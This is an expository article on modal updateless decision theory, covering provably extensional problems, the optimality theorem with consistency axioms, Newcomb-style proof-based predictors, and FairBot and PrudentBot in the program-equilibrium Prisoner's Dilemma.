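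Demski pointed out in the same comments that this amounts to a chicken rule without a separate step. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, then that action would provably lead to the best outcome, so the agent would have reason to take it.

The argument assumes that PA is sound and that PA can prove what each action leads to. PA cannot prove its own soundness, so the reasoning takes place outside the agent's system. PA can easily prove what each action leads to when the universe simply runs the agent, but it may be unable to when the universe's formulas contain boxes, for instance because the predictor searches for proofs instead of running the agent.

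### A program that computes the choice

Fallenstein and Nate Soares implemented modal UDT by extending the Haskell program that two contributors to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* had written for matches between modal agents. Their addition is only a few lines long and takes a decision problem, a default action and a number ℓ. It loops over outcomes and, for each outcome, loops over actions, testing whether the action provably leads to the outcome. The agent searches for proofs in PA when ℓ = 0 and in the stronger theory PA+ℓ when ℓ is larger.

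PA+ℓ proves X exactly when PA proves that the extra axiom implies X, so provability in PA+ℓ can be written in the same logic as □(¬□^ℓ⊥ → X). In a table of ranks, the agent therefore ignores ranks below ℓ when it judges whether X is provable.

The evaluator makes it easy to try small changes to the agent, so researchers can use it to test conjectures before looking for a proof. Fallenstein and Soares wrote it quickly and did not guarantee that it was correct, but it soon helped them find an error in one of their own arguments. Its answer for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on proofs contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. After they corrected the argument, their proof agreed with the program.

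## Fair problems, and the sense in which modal UDT is optimal on them

A universe can read the agent's source code, pay nothing to agents that run modal UDT and pay all other agents a million dollars. Modal UDT does badly there, but so would any theory that the universe singled out, so the result has no bearing on how well modal UDT chooses. Decision theories should therefore be compared on fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's action. Provability logic can define a class of such problems exactly. No modal decision theory is best on every problem in this class, but for each problem, modal UDT gets the best attainable outcome if it searches for proofs from strong enough axioms.

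### Provably extensional problems

Let P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) be the formulas of a modal decision problem. Write a ↔ b for the conjunction of a₁ ↔ b₁, …, aₘ ↔ bₘ, and P(a) ↔ P(b) for the matching conjunction over outcomes. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they arrive at the action.

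Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent passes this test, as does every problem that uses the action variables only outside boxes. In such a problem, each Pⱼ(a) combines the action variables with "and", "or" and "not". It may also contain boxed sentences, but these don't contain action variables, so they have the same truth value for every agent. Replacing each aᵢ with a bᵢ of the same truth value therefore can't change the truth value of Pⱼ(a). This makes the condition a tautology, so GL proves it.

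It may seem that every problem should pass. GL lets one replace a formula with an equivalent one anywhere, even inside a box, so two agents with equivalent action sentences should get the same outcome. But the substitution rule in *A primer on provability logic* applies only when GL proves the equivalence. Extensionality requires equal outcomes even when the two actions merely happen to coincide. For a counterexample, take the formula □a₁ and compare the sentences ⊤ and ¬□⊥. The condition becomes

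(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

Since ⊤ and □⊤ are theorems, this reduces to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent". That is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. GL proves only truths, so it does not prove the condition.

The counterexample is easy to turn into a decision problem. Suppose the universe gives the better outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1. One agent always takes action 1. Another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both in fact take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first agent, so only the first gets the better outcome.

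GL does prove a weaker statement for every modal problem, with an extra box in the premise:

(a ↔ b) ∧ □(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Every modal problem gives the same outcome to agents that PA can prove act alike. A provably extensional problem gives the same outcome to all agents that act alike, even if PA can't prove that they do.

Each provably extensional problem also has a definite table of payoffs. Let Pⱼ[i] be the sentence obtained from Pⱼ(a) by replacing aᵢ with ⊤ and every other action variable with ⊥. It means that an agent that always takes action i gets outcome j. Now let A be any agent and U the universe that results when A faces the problem. If Aᵢ is true, A's other action sentences are false, so A acts like the agent that always takes action i. Extensionality then gives, as a theorem of GL,

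Aᵢ → (Uⱼ ↔ Pⱼ[i]) for all i and j.

For each action i, exactly one of P₁[i], …, Pₙ[i] is true. The true map is the function that sends each action i to the outcome j for which Pⱼ[i] is true, and every agent that takes action i gets that outcome. PA may be unable to prove what the true map is, because the sentences Pⱼ[i] can contain boxes.

### Problems that pay for doing something else

In 2012 the LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by drnickbone, described fair problems on which timeless decision theory (TDT) loses to its rivals. TDT is Yudkowsky's theory and is closely related to UDT. In one of the problems, Omega offers the two boxes of Newcomb's problem and announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent in this same situation. Omega put $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. The other box always holds $1,000.

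A TDT agent reasons that its choice and the simulated choice are the same, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, take both, and get $1,001,000. The sum in the other box can be anything up to $1 million, so the other agent can win up to twice as much as the TDT agent. According to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, this is at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends on which boxes the agent takes, not on how it chose them.

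Some commenters disputed this. One argued that TDT agents don't face the same problem as everyone else, since every other agent knows that it is not the simulated one. Another imagined a program differing from TDT only in some irrelevant detail, so that it could tell itself apart from the simulated agent and safely take both boxes. But Omega could have simulated that variant instead. As the post had already noted, each version of the theory has a matching problem on which others do better.

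Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories in November 2014. Let T be any modal decision theory for at least two actions and two outcomes. The "evil" problem for T computes what T would do on this very problem. It gives the best outcome to an agent that does anything else and the second-best outcome to an agent that does the same. Let b stand for T's action, and define

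F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b), F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b), and Fⱼ(a, b) = ⊥ for every j above 2.

T uses its universe only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem supplies sentences B₁, …, Bₘ without variables for which GL proves

Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every i.

The evil problem is P(a) = F(a, B). Because B contains no action variables, P uses them only outside boxes, so it is provably extensional. P(B) is F(B, B), so the equation for B becomes Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)). T's action on P satisfies the same equation, which has a unique solution, so B is T's action on P. T therefore gets the second-best outcome. A theory that always takes some other action gets the best outcome.

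Since T was arbitrary, no modal decision theory is best on all fair problems. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports similar obstacles to optimality among modal agents that play against each other, and compares them to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning for games between Turing machines that can read each other's code.

For modal UDT itself, searching in PA with two actions and two outcomes, the ranks look like this:

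| Rank | action 1 → better | action 2 → better | action 1 → worse | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | worse |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | 2 | worse |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 1 | worse |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 | worse |

The agent gets the worse outcome at every rank because the universe's forecast always matches its action. As in Newcomb's problem, it takes each action once and then takes action 1 from rank 2 on. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the better outcome.

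### Randomising, and thinking for longer

A commenter on Fallenstein's construction pointed out that the difficulty disappears if the agent randomises in a way the universe can't observe. If T decides by flipping a fair coin, and the universe forecasts T's action by running T with a separate coin, T's action differs from the forecast half the time, and no other agent can do better against a random forecast.

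A universe that calculates T's probabilities can defeat this strategy, as a second problem in *Problematic Problems for TDT* shows. Omega presents ten boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega has calculated which box a TDT agent is least likely to take and put $1 million in it, choosing the lowest number in a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than to take each box with probability one tenth. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and the agent finds it 10 per cent of the time. Any other agent can follow the same reasoning and take box 1. As the number of boxes grows, the TDT agent's chance of finding the money approaches zero, while an agent that takes box 1 still always finds it.

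The commenter replied that the rival wins by a computational trick. It has to think for strictly longer than its opponent, because it must work out what the opponent does to find the money. Nobody should expect an agent with ten years to think to match one with eleven. The rival is better informed rather than wiser, since the losing agent could do just as well if it were told what the rival decides.

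This fairly describes a rival that calculates its answer, but not the agent that always takes action 2, which beats modal UDT in the table above without calculating anything. That agent succeeds by luck, and it would take $5 over $10 if action 2 happened to give $5. Still, its success means the impossibility result doesn't depend on giving the rival more time.

Telling the losing agent what the rival does may not help either. The same commenter soon noticed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent told that a causal agent takes both boxes. The UDT agent should still take one box, because if this information led it to take both, the simulated agent would do the same and the opaque box would be empty. The causal agent takes both and gets $1,000 more. The UDT agent knows what the rival does but has no independent proof of how much the rival gets.

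### The optimality theorem

One has to choose the theory T before one can build the evil problem that defeats it. In the optimality theorem, one instead starts from a problem and then chooses axioms for modal UDT that suit it.

**Theorem.** For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ of GL such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any modal agent can get on that problem.

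Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved the first version, for agents that search only proofs of limited length. Easwaran was visiting for two days, and *Third-person counterfactuals* describes the result as quick and surprising to them. Fallenstein then adapted it to modal logic.

PA+φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. As with PA+ℓ, the only change to the agent's formula is that □(φ → X) replaces each □X. The universe still occurs only inside boxes, so this version of modal UDT is also a modal decision theory and has a unique action on every problem.

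The simplest choice of φ is a complete description of the true map. For each action i, exactly one of the sentences P₁[i], …, Pₙ[i] is true. Let φ be the conjunction of these true sentences, one for each action.

Every agent takes exactly one action and gets the outcome that the true map assigns to that action. So no agent can do better than t, the best outcome the map assigns to any action. Let s be the first action in modal UDT's search order to which the map assigns t. The proof shows that modal UDT in PA+φ takes action s.

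The first half shows that the agent can find a proof of Aₛ → Uₜ:

1. Aₛ → (Uₜ ↔ Pₜ[s]), which GL proves because the problem is provably extensional.
2. φ → Pₜ[s], because Pₜ[s] is one of the sentences that make up φ.
3. φ → (Aₛ → Uₜ), from lines 1 and 2.

So PA+φ proves Aₛ → Uₜ, and the search stops there if it hasn't stopped earlier. These lines never use the definition of modal UDT, so PA+φ proves the same implication about every agent that faces the problem.

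The second half shows that the search doesn't stop earlier. Suppose it did, at an implication Aᵢ → Uⱼ. The agent would then take action i, so Aᵢ would be true. PA is sound and φ is true, so everything that PA+φ proves is true, including Aᵢ → Uⱼ. The agent would therefore get outcome j. There are two cases:

- If j is better than t, the agent would get more than any agent can get, which is impossible.
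- If j is t itself, then i comes before s in the search order, and the map sends i to t. But s is the first action that the map sends to t.

So the search stops at Aₛ → Uₜ, the agent takes action s, and it gets outcome t.

As in the simpler problems, a spurious proof can't mislead the agent, because it acts on the first proof it finds and, since φ is true, everything it proves is true. If the axiom φ were false, the agent could prove that a bad action leads to the best outcome, and then take it.

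Slepnev's older agent, with its explicit chicken rule, is also optimal in this sense. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that Fallenstein checked this.

The theorem is compatible with evil problems. Modal UDT in PA does badly on its own evil problem, but modal UDT in PA+φ does as well as possible there if φ describes the true map. This is because the problem computes only the action of modal UDT in PA, which is a different agent from modal UDT in PA+φ. But modal UDT in PA+φ has its own evil problem, and doing as well as possible on that one requires a further axiom φ′.

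### Matching a rival

φ lists the outcome of every action, so it comes close to giving the agent the answer. Paul Christiano suggested a version that requires less of φ, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Let R be any modal decision theory. Suppose R takes action r and gets outcome v on some provably extensional problem, and φ is a true sentence from which PA can prove both facts. Then modal UDT in PA+φ gets outcome v or a better one.

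The proof resembles the first half of the one above. PA+φ proves that R takes action r and gets outcome v. By extensionality, it proves Pᵥ[r], which means that any agent that always takes action r gets v. By extensionality again, it proves Aᵣ → Uᵥ about modal UDT's own action and outcome. The search goes through outcomes from best to worst, so it stops at this implication or at an earlier one whose outcome is at least as good. Since PA+φ is sound, the agent gets the outcome in the implication where the search stops.

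The original theorem follows if R is the theory that always takes action s. PA alone can prove what this R does, so φ only has to determine what outcome R gets. The single sentence Pₜ[s] is enough for that, so the agent doesn't need the rest of the map.

Modal UDT in PA+φ loses to some rival R on its own evil problem. Christiano's version implies that modal UDT would do at least as well as R if PA+φ could prove both R's action and R's outcome there, so no true φ can give an agent this information about its own evil problem. In the version of Newcomb's problem with the informed UDT agent, that agent knows that the causal agent takes both boxes. But the causal agent's payoff depends on the simulated UDT agent, so the UDT agent can't prove what that payoff is without first proving something about its own choice.

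### Why consistency is always enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, another contributor to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, further simplified the result by finding that no problem needs its own special axiom, because φ can always be the consistency axiom ¬□^ℓ⊥ for some large enough ℓ. The comments under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* derive this from the fact that, for large enough ℓ, ¬□^ℓ⊥ decides any given modal sentence without variables. The commenter later found this fact in George Boolos's work.

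This follows from how truth values change with rank. Suppose a sentence without variables contains k different boxed sentences, counting those inside other boxes. As the rank rises, the pattern of truth values of these boxed sentences changes at most k times. Once two neighbouring ranks have the same pattern, it never changes again, so it settles by rank k. So if the whole sentence is true in arithmetic, it is true at every rank from k onwards, and PA+k proves it.

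The bound can't be lower in general. The sentence ¬□^k⊥ contains k boxed sentences and first becomes true at rank k.

This argument assumes that a single row of worlds is enough to evaluate sentences without variables, although GL in general also needs models with branches. A single row is enough because GL agrees on these sentences with a stronger logic, GL.3, which is complete for finite linear models, as *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) explains. Their project also provides a computer-checked proof, in Lean, of Solovay's theorem that GL captures exactly what arithmetic can prove about provability.

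Each sentence in the description of the true map has no variables, so it is true from some rank onwards. If ℓ is at least the highest of these ranks, PA+ℓ proves all of φ, and therefore everything required for the first half of the optimality proof. PA+ℓ is also sound, since its extra axiom is true, so the second half holds too. Any larger ℓ also works, because ¬□^ℓ⊥ implies all the weaker consistency axioms.

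The evil problem for modal UDT in PA is a small example. The universe's forecast is action 1 at rank 0, action 2 at rank 1 and action 1 from rank 2 on. The map from actions to outcomes is therefore wrong at rank 1 and correct from rank 2 on. An agent that searches in PA+2 ignores ranks 0 and 1:

| Rank | Universe's forecast | Action of modal UDT in PA+2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | worse |
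| 1 | 2 | 1 | better |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | worse |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | better |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | better |

Up to rank 2 the agent has no ranks to check, so every implication counts as provable. This includes the implication from action 1 to the better outcome, so the agent takes action 1. At rank 2, action 1 does not lead to the better outcome. From rank 3 on, the agent takes action 2, which differs from the forecast, and gets the better outcome. The forecast no longer depends on the agent's own action, because it predicts what modal UDT in PA does. PA+1 would also have been enough here, as the same method shows, but the general argument guarantees success only from PA+2 on.

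Counting boxes strengthens the theorem about single problems. For a given ℓ, modal UDT in PA+ℓ is optimal on every provably extensional problem whose sentences Pⱼ[i] each contain at most ℓ different boxed sentences. One agent can therefore handle an unlimited number of problems up to a fixed level of complexity. The agent's own evil problem always exceeds that level, because the forecast in that problem contains the agent's formula and all its boxes.

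### What the theorem leaves out

Someone has to choose ℓ for the agent. A person who knows the problem can find a safe value by counting boxes, without knowing the true map. But no value is safe for all problems, and an agent gets no signal that its ℓ is too small. On its own evil problem, modal UDT in PA correctly proves that action 1 leads to the worse outcome, takes action 1, and gets no indication that another agent could have done better.

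An exchange under *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes an agent that starts with PA and, whenever it can't prove what an action leads to, moves to PA+1, then PA+2, and so on up to some limit. Fallenstein hoped that such agents would approach optimality as the limit grows. But for any fixed limit, the agent is still a modal decision theory and has an evil problem.

One could also give the agent all the consistency axioms at once by having it search for proofs in PA+ω. This theory is sound and proves every true sentence of GL without variables, so both halves of the optimality proof still work, and the agent is optimal on every provably extensional modal problem. It avoids the impossibility result only because it is not a modal decision theory. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that every sentence of GL without variables is decided by some PA+n, but no PA+n decides whether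 PA+ω is consistent. So GL can't express provability in PA+ω, and no modal universe can compute what this agent does. A universe written in the full language of arithmetic can compute this, and it can be evil to this agent too.

All of these agents need a halting oracle. The version for proofs of limited length avoids the oracle, but it is more complicated, and its agent needs a long enough search as well as strong enough axioms.

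The meaning of "best" is more open to dispute. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the theorem compares modal UDT with other agents, rather than with modal UDT itself taking a different action. Fallenstein and the others chose the first comparison because it seemed easier to analyse, although the second seems to be what matters. The two comparisons give different results on an evil problem. According to the true map, action 2 leads to the better outcome, and an agent that always takes action 2 gets it. But if modal UDT in PA took action 2, the forecast would also be action 2 and modal UDT would still get the worse outcome, so it has made no mistake by the second comparison.

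In a variant from the comments under *Problematic Problems for TDT*, this disagreement arises without any suspicion of discrimination. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a causal agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. It puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 on heads and $1,001,000 on tails, an average of $501,000. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000. The causal agent gets more even though Omega is equally likely to simulate either agent. If the TDT agent also took both boxes, the opaque box would always be empty and both agents would get $1,000. The commenter describes such cases as problems in which an agent can do as well as it possibly can and still do worse than another agent.

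The true map also contains every mathematical fact the payoffs depend on, including facts the agent has not yet worked out. If Omega's coin in counterfactual mugging is a mathematical statement, the map already records how the coin landed, so an agent that is optimal by this standard has no reason to pay.

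## Predictors that prove instead of simulate

The optimality theorem covers problems in which the universe runs the agent and uses the result. In other problems, the universe fills a box or chooses a move based on what it can prove about the agent. The agent's action then appears inside a □ in the universe's formulas, so the problem need not be provably extensional, and the theorem may not apply. Modal UDT still takes exactly one action in every such problem, but often a poor one.

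### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for a proof

Let A mean that the agent takes one box. The predictor now puts the million in the opaque box exactly when PA proves A, so the opaque box is full if □A is true. From best to worst, the outcomes are:

- $1,001,000 if ¬A ∧ □A
- $1,000,000 if A ∧ □A
- $1,000 if ¬A ∧ ¬□A
- $0 if A ∧ ¬□A

The best outcome never occurs, because PA does not prove falsehoods. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, since PA can prove that it takes one box, and no agent can get more.

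After their program had corrected them, Fallenstein and Soares proved that modal UDT takes its default action here, whatever that action is. The ranks show this for an agent that tries one-boxing before two-boxing:

| Rank | one box → $1,001,000 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | one box → $1,000,000 | Action | Opaque box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
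| 1 | no | yes | yes | two boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 | no | no | no | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

At rank 1 the agent takes both boxes, because "two boxes → $1,001,000" has not yet failed. The opaque box is still full, since A was true at rank 0, so the implication holds at rank 1 and the agent takes both boxes again at rank 2. By then □A is false and the agent gets only $1,000. At rank 3 the agent takes one box, because "one box → $1,000,000" was true at rank 0 and the agent has not one-boxed since, but the opaque box is now empty. The other five implications failed earlier. One-boxing earned $1,000,000 at rank 0 and two-boxing earned $1,001,000 at rank 1, so PA cannot prove that either action leads to less. From rank 4 on, the search finds nothing.

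The opaque box is empty whichever action is the default, because PA proves only sentences that are true at every rank, and A is false at ranks 1 and 2. An agent that defaults to one-boxing gets nothing, and an agent that defaults to two-boxing gets $1,000.

Stronger axioms do not help. Suppose the agent searches in PA+φ for some true φ, and let r be the lowest rank at which φ is true. Up to rank r every implication counts as provable, so the agent takes one box. At rank r+1 it has refuted "one box → $1,001,000" but not "two boxes → $1,001,000", so it takes both boxes. A is therefore false at that rank, so PA does not prove A and the opaque box is empty. Reversing the search order does not help either, because the agent then takes both boxes at rank 0. In PA, by the same method, this reversed agent ends up taking one box and getting $0 whatever its default, because "one box → $0" is the only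 implication that remains provable.

A predictor that runs the agent forecasts A, while one that searches for a proof forecasts □A, the statement that PA proves A. For modal UDT these forecasts differ, because the agent's action depends on which of its proof searches fail. Proving in PA that a search fails would also prove PA's consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

### Two universes that no modal theory can satisfy

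Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that no modal decision theory, including modal UDT, can do as well as possible against all predictors of this kind. Suppose an agent has two actions, a and ¬a, and there are two universes, each with a good and a bad outcome. In the first universe, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes a, and in the second, exactly when PA proves that the agent takes ¬a. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first universe and one that always takes ¬a succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both.

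Let T be any modal decision theory. Write T₁ for "T takes a in the first universe" and T₂ for "T takes a in the second". The proof needs one lemma:

□⊥ → (T₁ ↔ T₂).

T's formula mentions its universe only inside boxes. If □⊥ is true, every sentence that begins with □ is also true, so each boxed part of the formula can be replaced with ⊤. This leaves the same formula for both universes, so T's output at rank 0 is the same in both. GL proves the lemma, and therefore PA does too.

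Now suppose that T gets the good outcome in both universes.

1. PA proves T₁, because the first universe is good.
2. PA proves ¬T₂, because the second universe is good.
3. PA proves ¬(T₁ ↔ T₂), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA proves ¬□⊥, from line 3 and the lemma.

Line 4 says that PA proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The evil problem of the previous section also defeats every modal theory, but its universe must contain a copy of the theory it defeats. LaVictoire's two universes are simple, fixed in advance and mention no particular theory. The optimality theorem worked by choosing φ after seeing the problem, but that does not help here. Modal UDT takes its first-listed action at rank 0 whatever φ is. If that action is a, PA can never prove that the agent takes ¬a, so no φ secures the good outcome in the second universe.

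LaVictoire described the problems the theorem covers as truly one-player games, in which the agent proves things about the universe but the universe only runs the agent. He was unhappy that the name "modal UDT" had stuck to an agent that fails in this way to do what the philosophical idea of updatelessness was meant to do.

### FairBot

A second player who reasons about the first is a universe of this kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, both get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so classical game theory predicts that both defect. The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code.

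The oldest program that exploits this, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee proposed it independently in the 1980s. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other.

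FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each is waiting for a proof about the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. The two programs may be in different languages, so the proof uses only their definitions, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A:

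1. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from the two definitions.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Working through the ranks gives the same answer. Both programs cooperate at rank 0, where everything counts as provable, and their cooperation at each rank provides the proof needed at the next. The tie between cooperation and defection breaks toward cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects without one.

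The two programs do not have to use the same axioms. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a FairBot searching in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one searching in PA+1, although the two theories contradict each other. It is enough that both theories contain a common theory that can carry out the argument.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A program that replaces one of them gets at most $2 if it cooperates with the remaining FairBot, and $1 if it defects, because FairBot then defects too. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing their own. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument from Löb's theorem to derive mutual cooperation between FairBots.

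### PrudentBot and the search for a best player

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets $2 when it could have gotten $3 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as a defect and argues the point with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating.

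PrudentBot corrects the flaw with a second test. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and therefore that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot itself passes the second test for the same reason, and Löb's theorem again yields mutual cooperation. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself, because PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

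To cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, a program must test how its opponent behaves toward a third program. Suppose a program considers only what PA proves about how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The program therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both.

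FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents in the sense of the 2014 work. A modal agent's action depends on a modal formula about what its opponent provably does against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The fixed-point theorem determines the result of every match. A modal agent treats two opponents the same if they provably behave alike, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent.

There is no best modal agent, for reasons that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates with three opponents:

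- TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so punishes good play elsewhere. For any two modal agents that ever act differently, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.
- JustBot cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that recognises FairBot's source code can cooperate with FairBot alone and exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot and JustBot behave identically.
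- WaitFairBot is a FairBot that searches in PA+K for its proof and cooperates only if that theory is consistent. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. The 2014 work asserts this but only sketches how to prove it.

The paper suggests that an agent is unlikely to meet a TrollBot in practice, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against opponents that arise naturally, so optimality may not be hopeless. It leaves open whether this idea can be made precise.

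### Modal UDT as a player

Against FairBot, modal UDT faces the equivalent of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for a proof. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that modal UDT does, so cooperating corresponds to taking one box, and FairBot's cooperation to the opaque box being full. The payoffs $3, $2, $1 and $0 have the same order as before, and the same table applies. Modal UDT takes its default action and FairBot defects. If the default is to cooperate, modal UDT gets nothing, which can never happen to FairBot or PrudentBot. If the default is to defect, it gets $1, although always cooperating would have earned $2.

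Modal UDT cooperates with an exact copy of itself, and each copy gets $2. Both copies satisfy the same modal equations, so PA proves that they act alike, and each in effect faces a predictor that runs it. This success depends on an arbitrary detail, the order in which the program tries actions, as the following match shows. X and Y are both modal UDT, but X tries cooperating first and Y tries defecting first.

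| Rank | X | Y | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | $0 | $3 |
| 1 | defects | defects | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | $2 | $2 |
| 4 | default | default | depends on the defaults | depends on the defaults |

By rank 3 each agent has received two different payoffs for each of its actions. No action therefore implies a particular payoff any longer, and both agents use their defaults from then on.

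A commenter on the forum post *A simple approach to 5-and-10* argued in general terms that two such reasoners will be unpredictable to each other and fail to find enough implications to choose by. The commenter considered modal UDT a theory for single players only, and thought nobody should expect single-player decision theory to yield game theory without further work. Another participant disagreed, citing the 2014 results as a sign that a single-player theory should be enough. Those results, however, concern programs that someone designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its formula contains no payoffs, whereas modal UDT starts from the payoffs and has to derive that cooperation is worth proving.

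### Proof searches of limited length

FairBot as defined above needs a halting oracle. A version that ordinary computers can run searches only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem has a counterpart for bounded proofs, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that two copies of the bounded FairBot therefore cooperate once k is large enough. The self-referential sentence in Löb's argument gives one finite proof, which avoids an endless regress in which each copy needs a proof that the other finds a proof.

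Bounded searches make other matches harder to settle. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study the bounded FairBot under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With unlimited searches, ranks settle the match between them at once. Let d mean that DupocBot cooperates and c that CupodBot does:

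d ↔ □c, c ↔ ¬□¬d.

At rank 0, d is true and c is false. At every later rank, d is false and c is true, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This reasoning relies on proof searches that fail. If proofs are limited to k symbols, the proof that a search fails may be longer than k. The outcome of the bounded match had been an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues solve it with a symmetry. In their proof system, two constants stand for the actions, and an axiom says that one constant is 0 and the other is 1 without fixing which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so either both programs' searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates. The system proves only true statements, so both searches must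 fail. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. They solve it for this system, and the argument depends on its treating the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues checked the solution in Lean, which Berns (2026) had already used to formalise the unbounded modal agents.

### When the agent can predict its predictor

Limits on proof search also let an agent out-think its predictor. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor does, so it learns whether the opaque box is full before it chooses. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that took only the opaque box would get $1 million.

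*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem, and proof-based UDT takes one box in one version and both boxes in the other. Both versions use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

In the favourable version, the predictor looks through all proofs in PA and fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks through proofs in ZFC up to some large length N, in modal UDT's order, and takes both boxes if it finds nothing. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can reproduce it step by step. If the agent takes one box, PA therefore proves that it does. Conversely, ZFC knows that whatever PA proves about the agent is true. ZFC thus has a short proof that

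A ↔ □A,

with A again meaning that the agent takes one box. The agent can use this to prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better. If it acted on a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, for example, PA would prove that it takes both boxes and the opaque box would be empty, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. The agent takes one box and gets the million.

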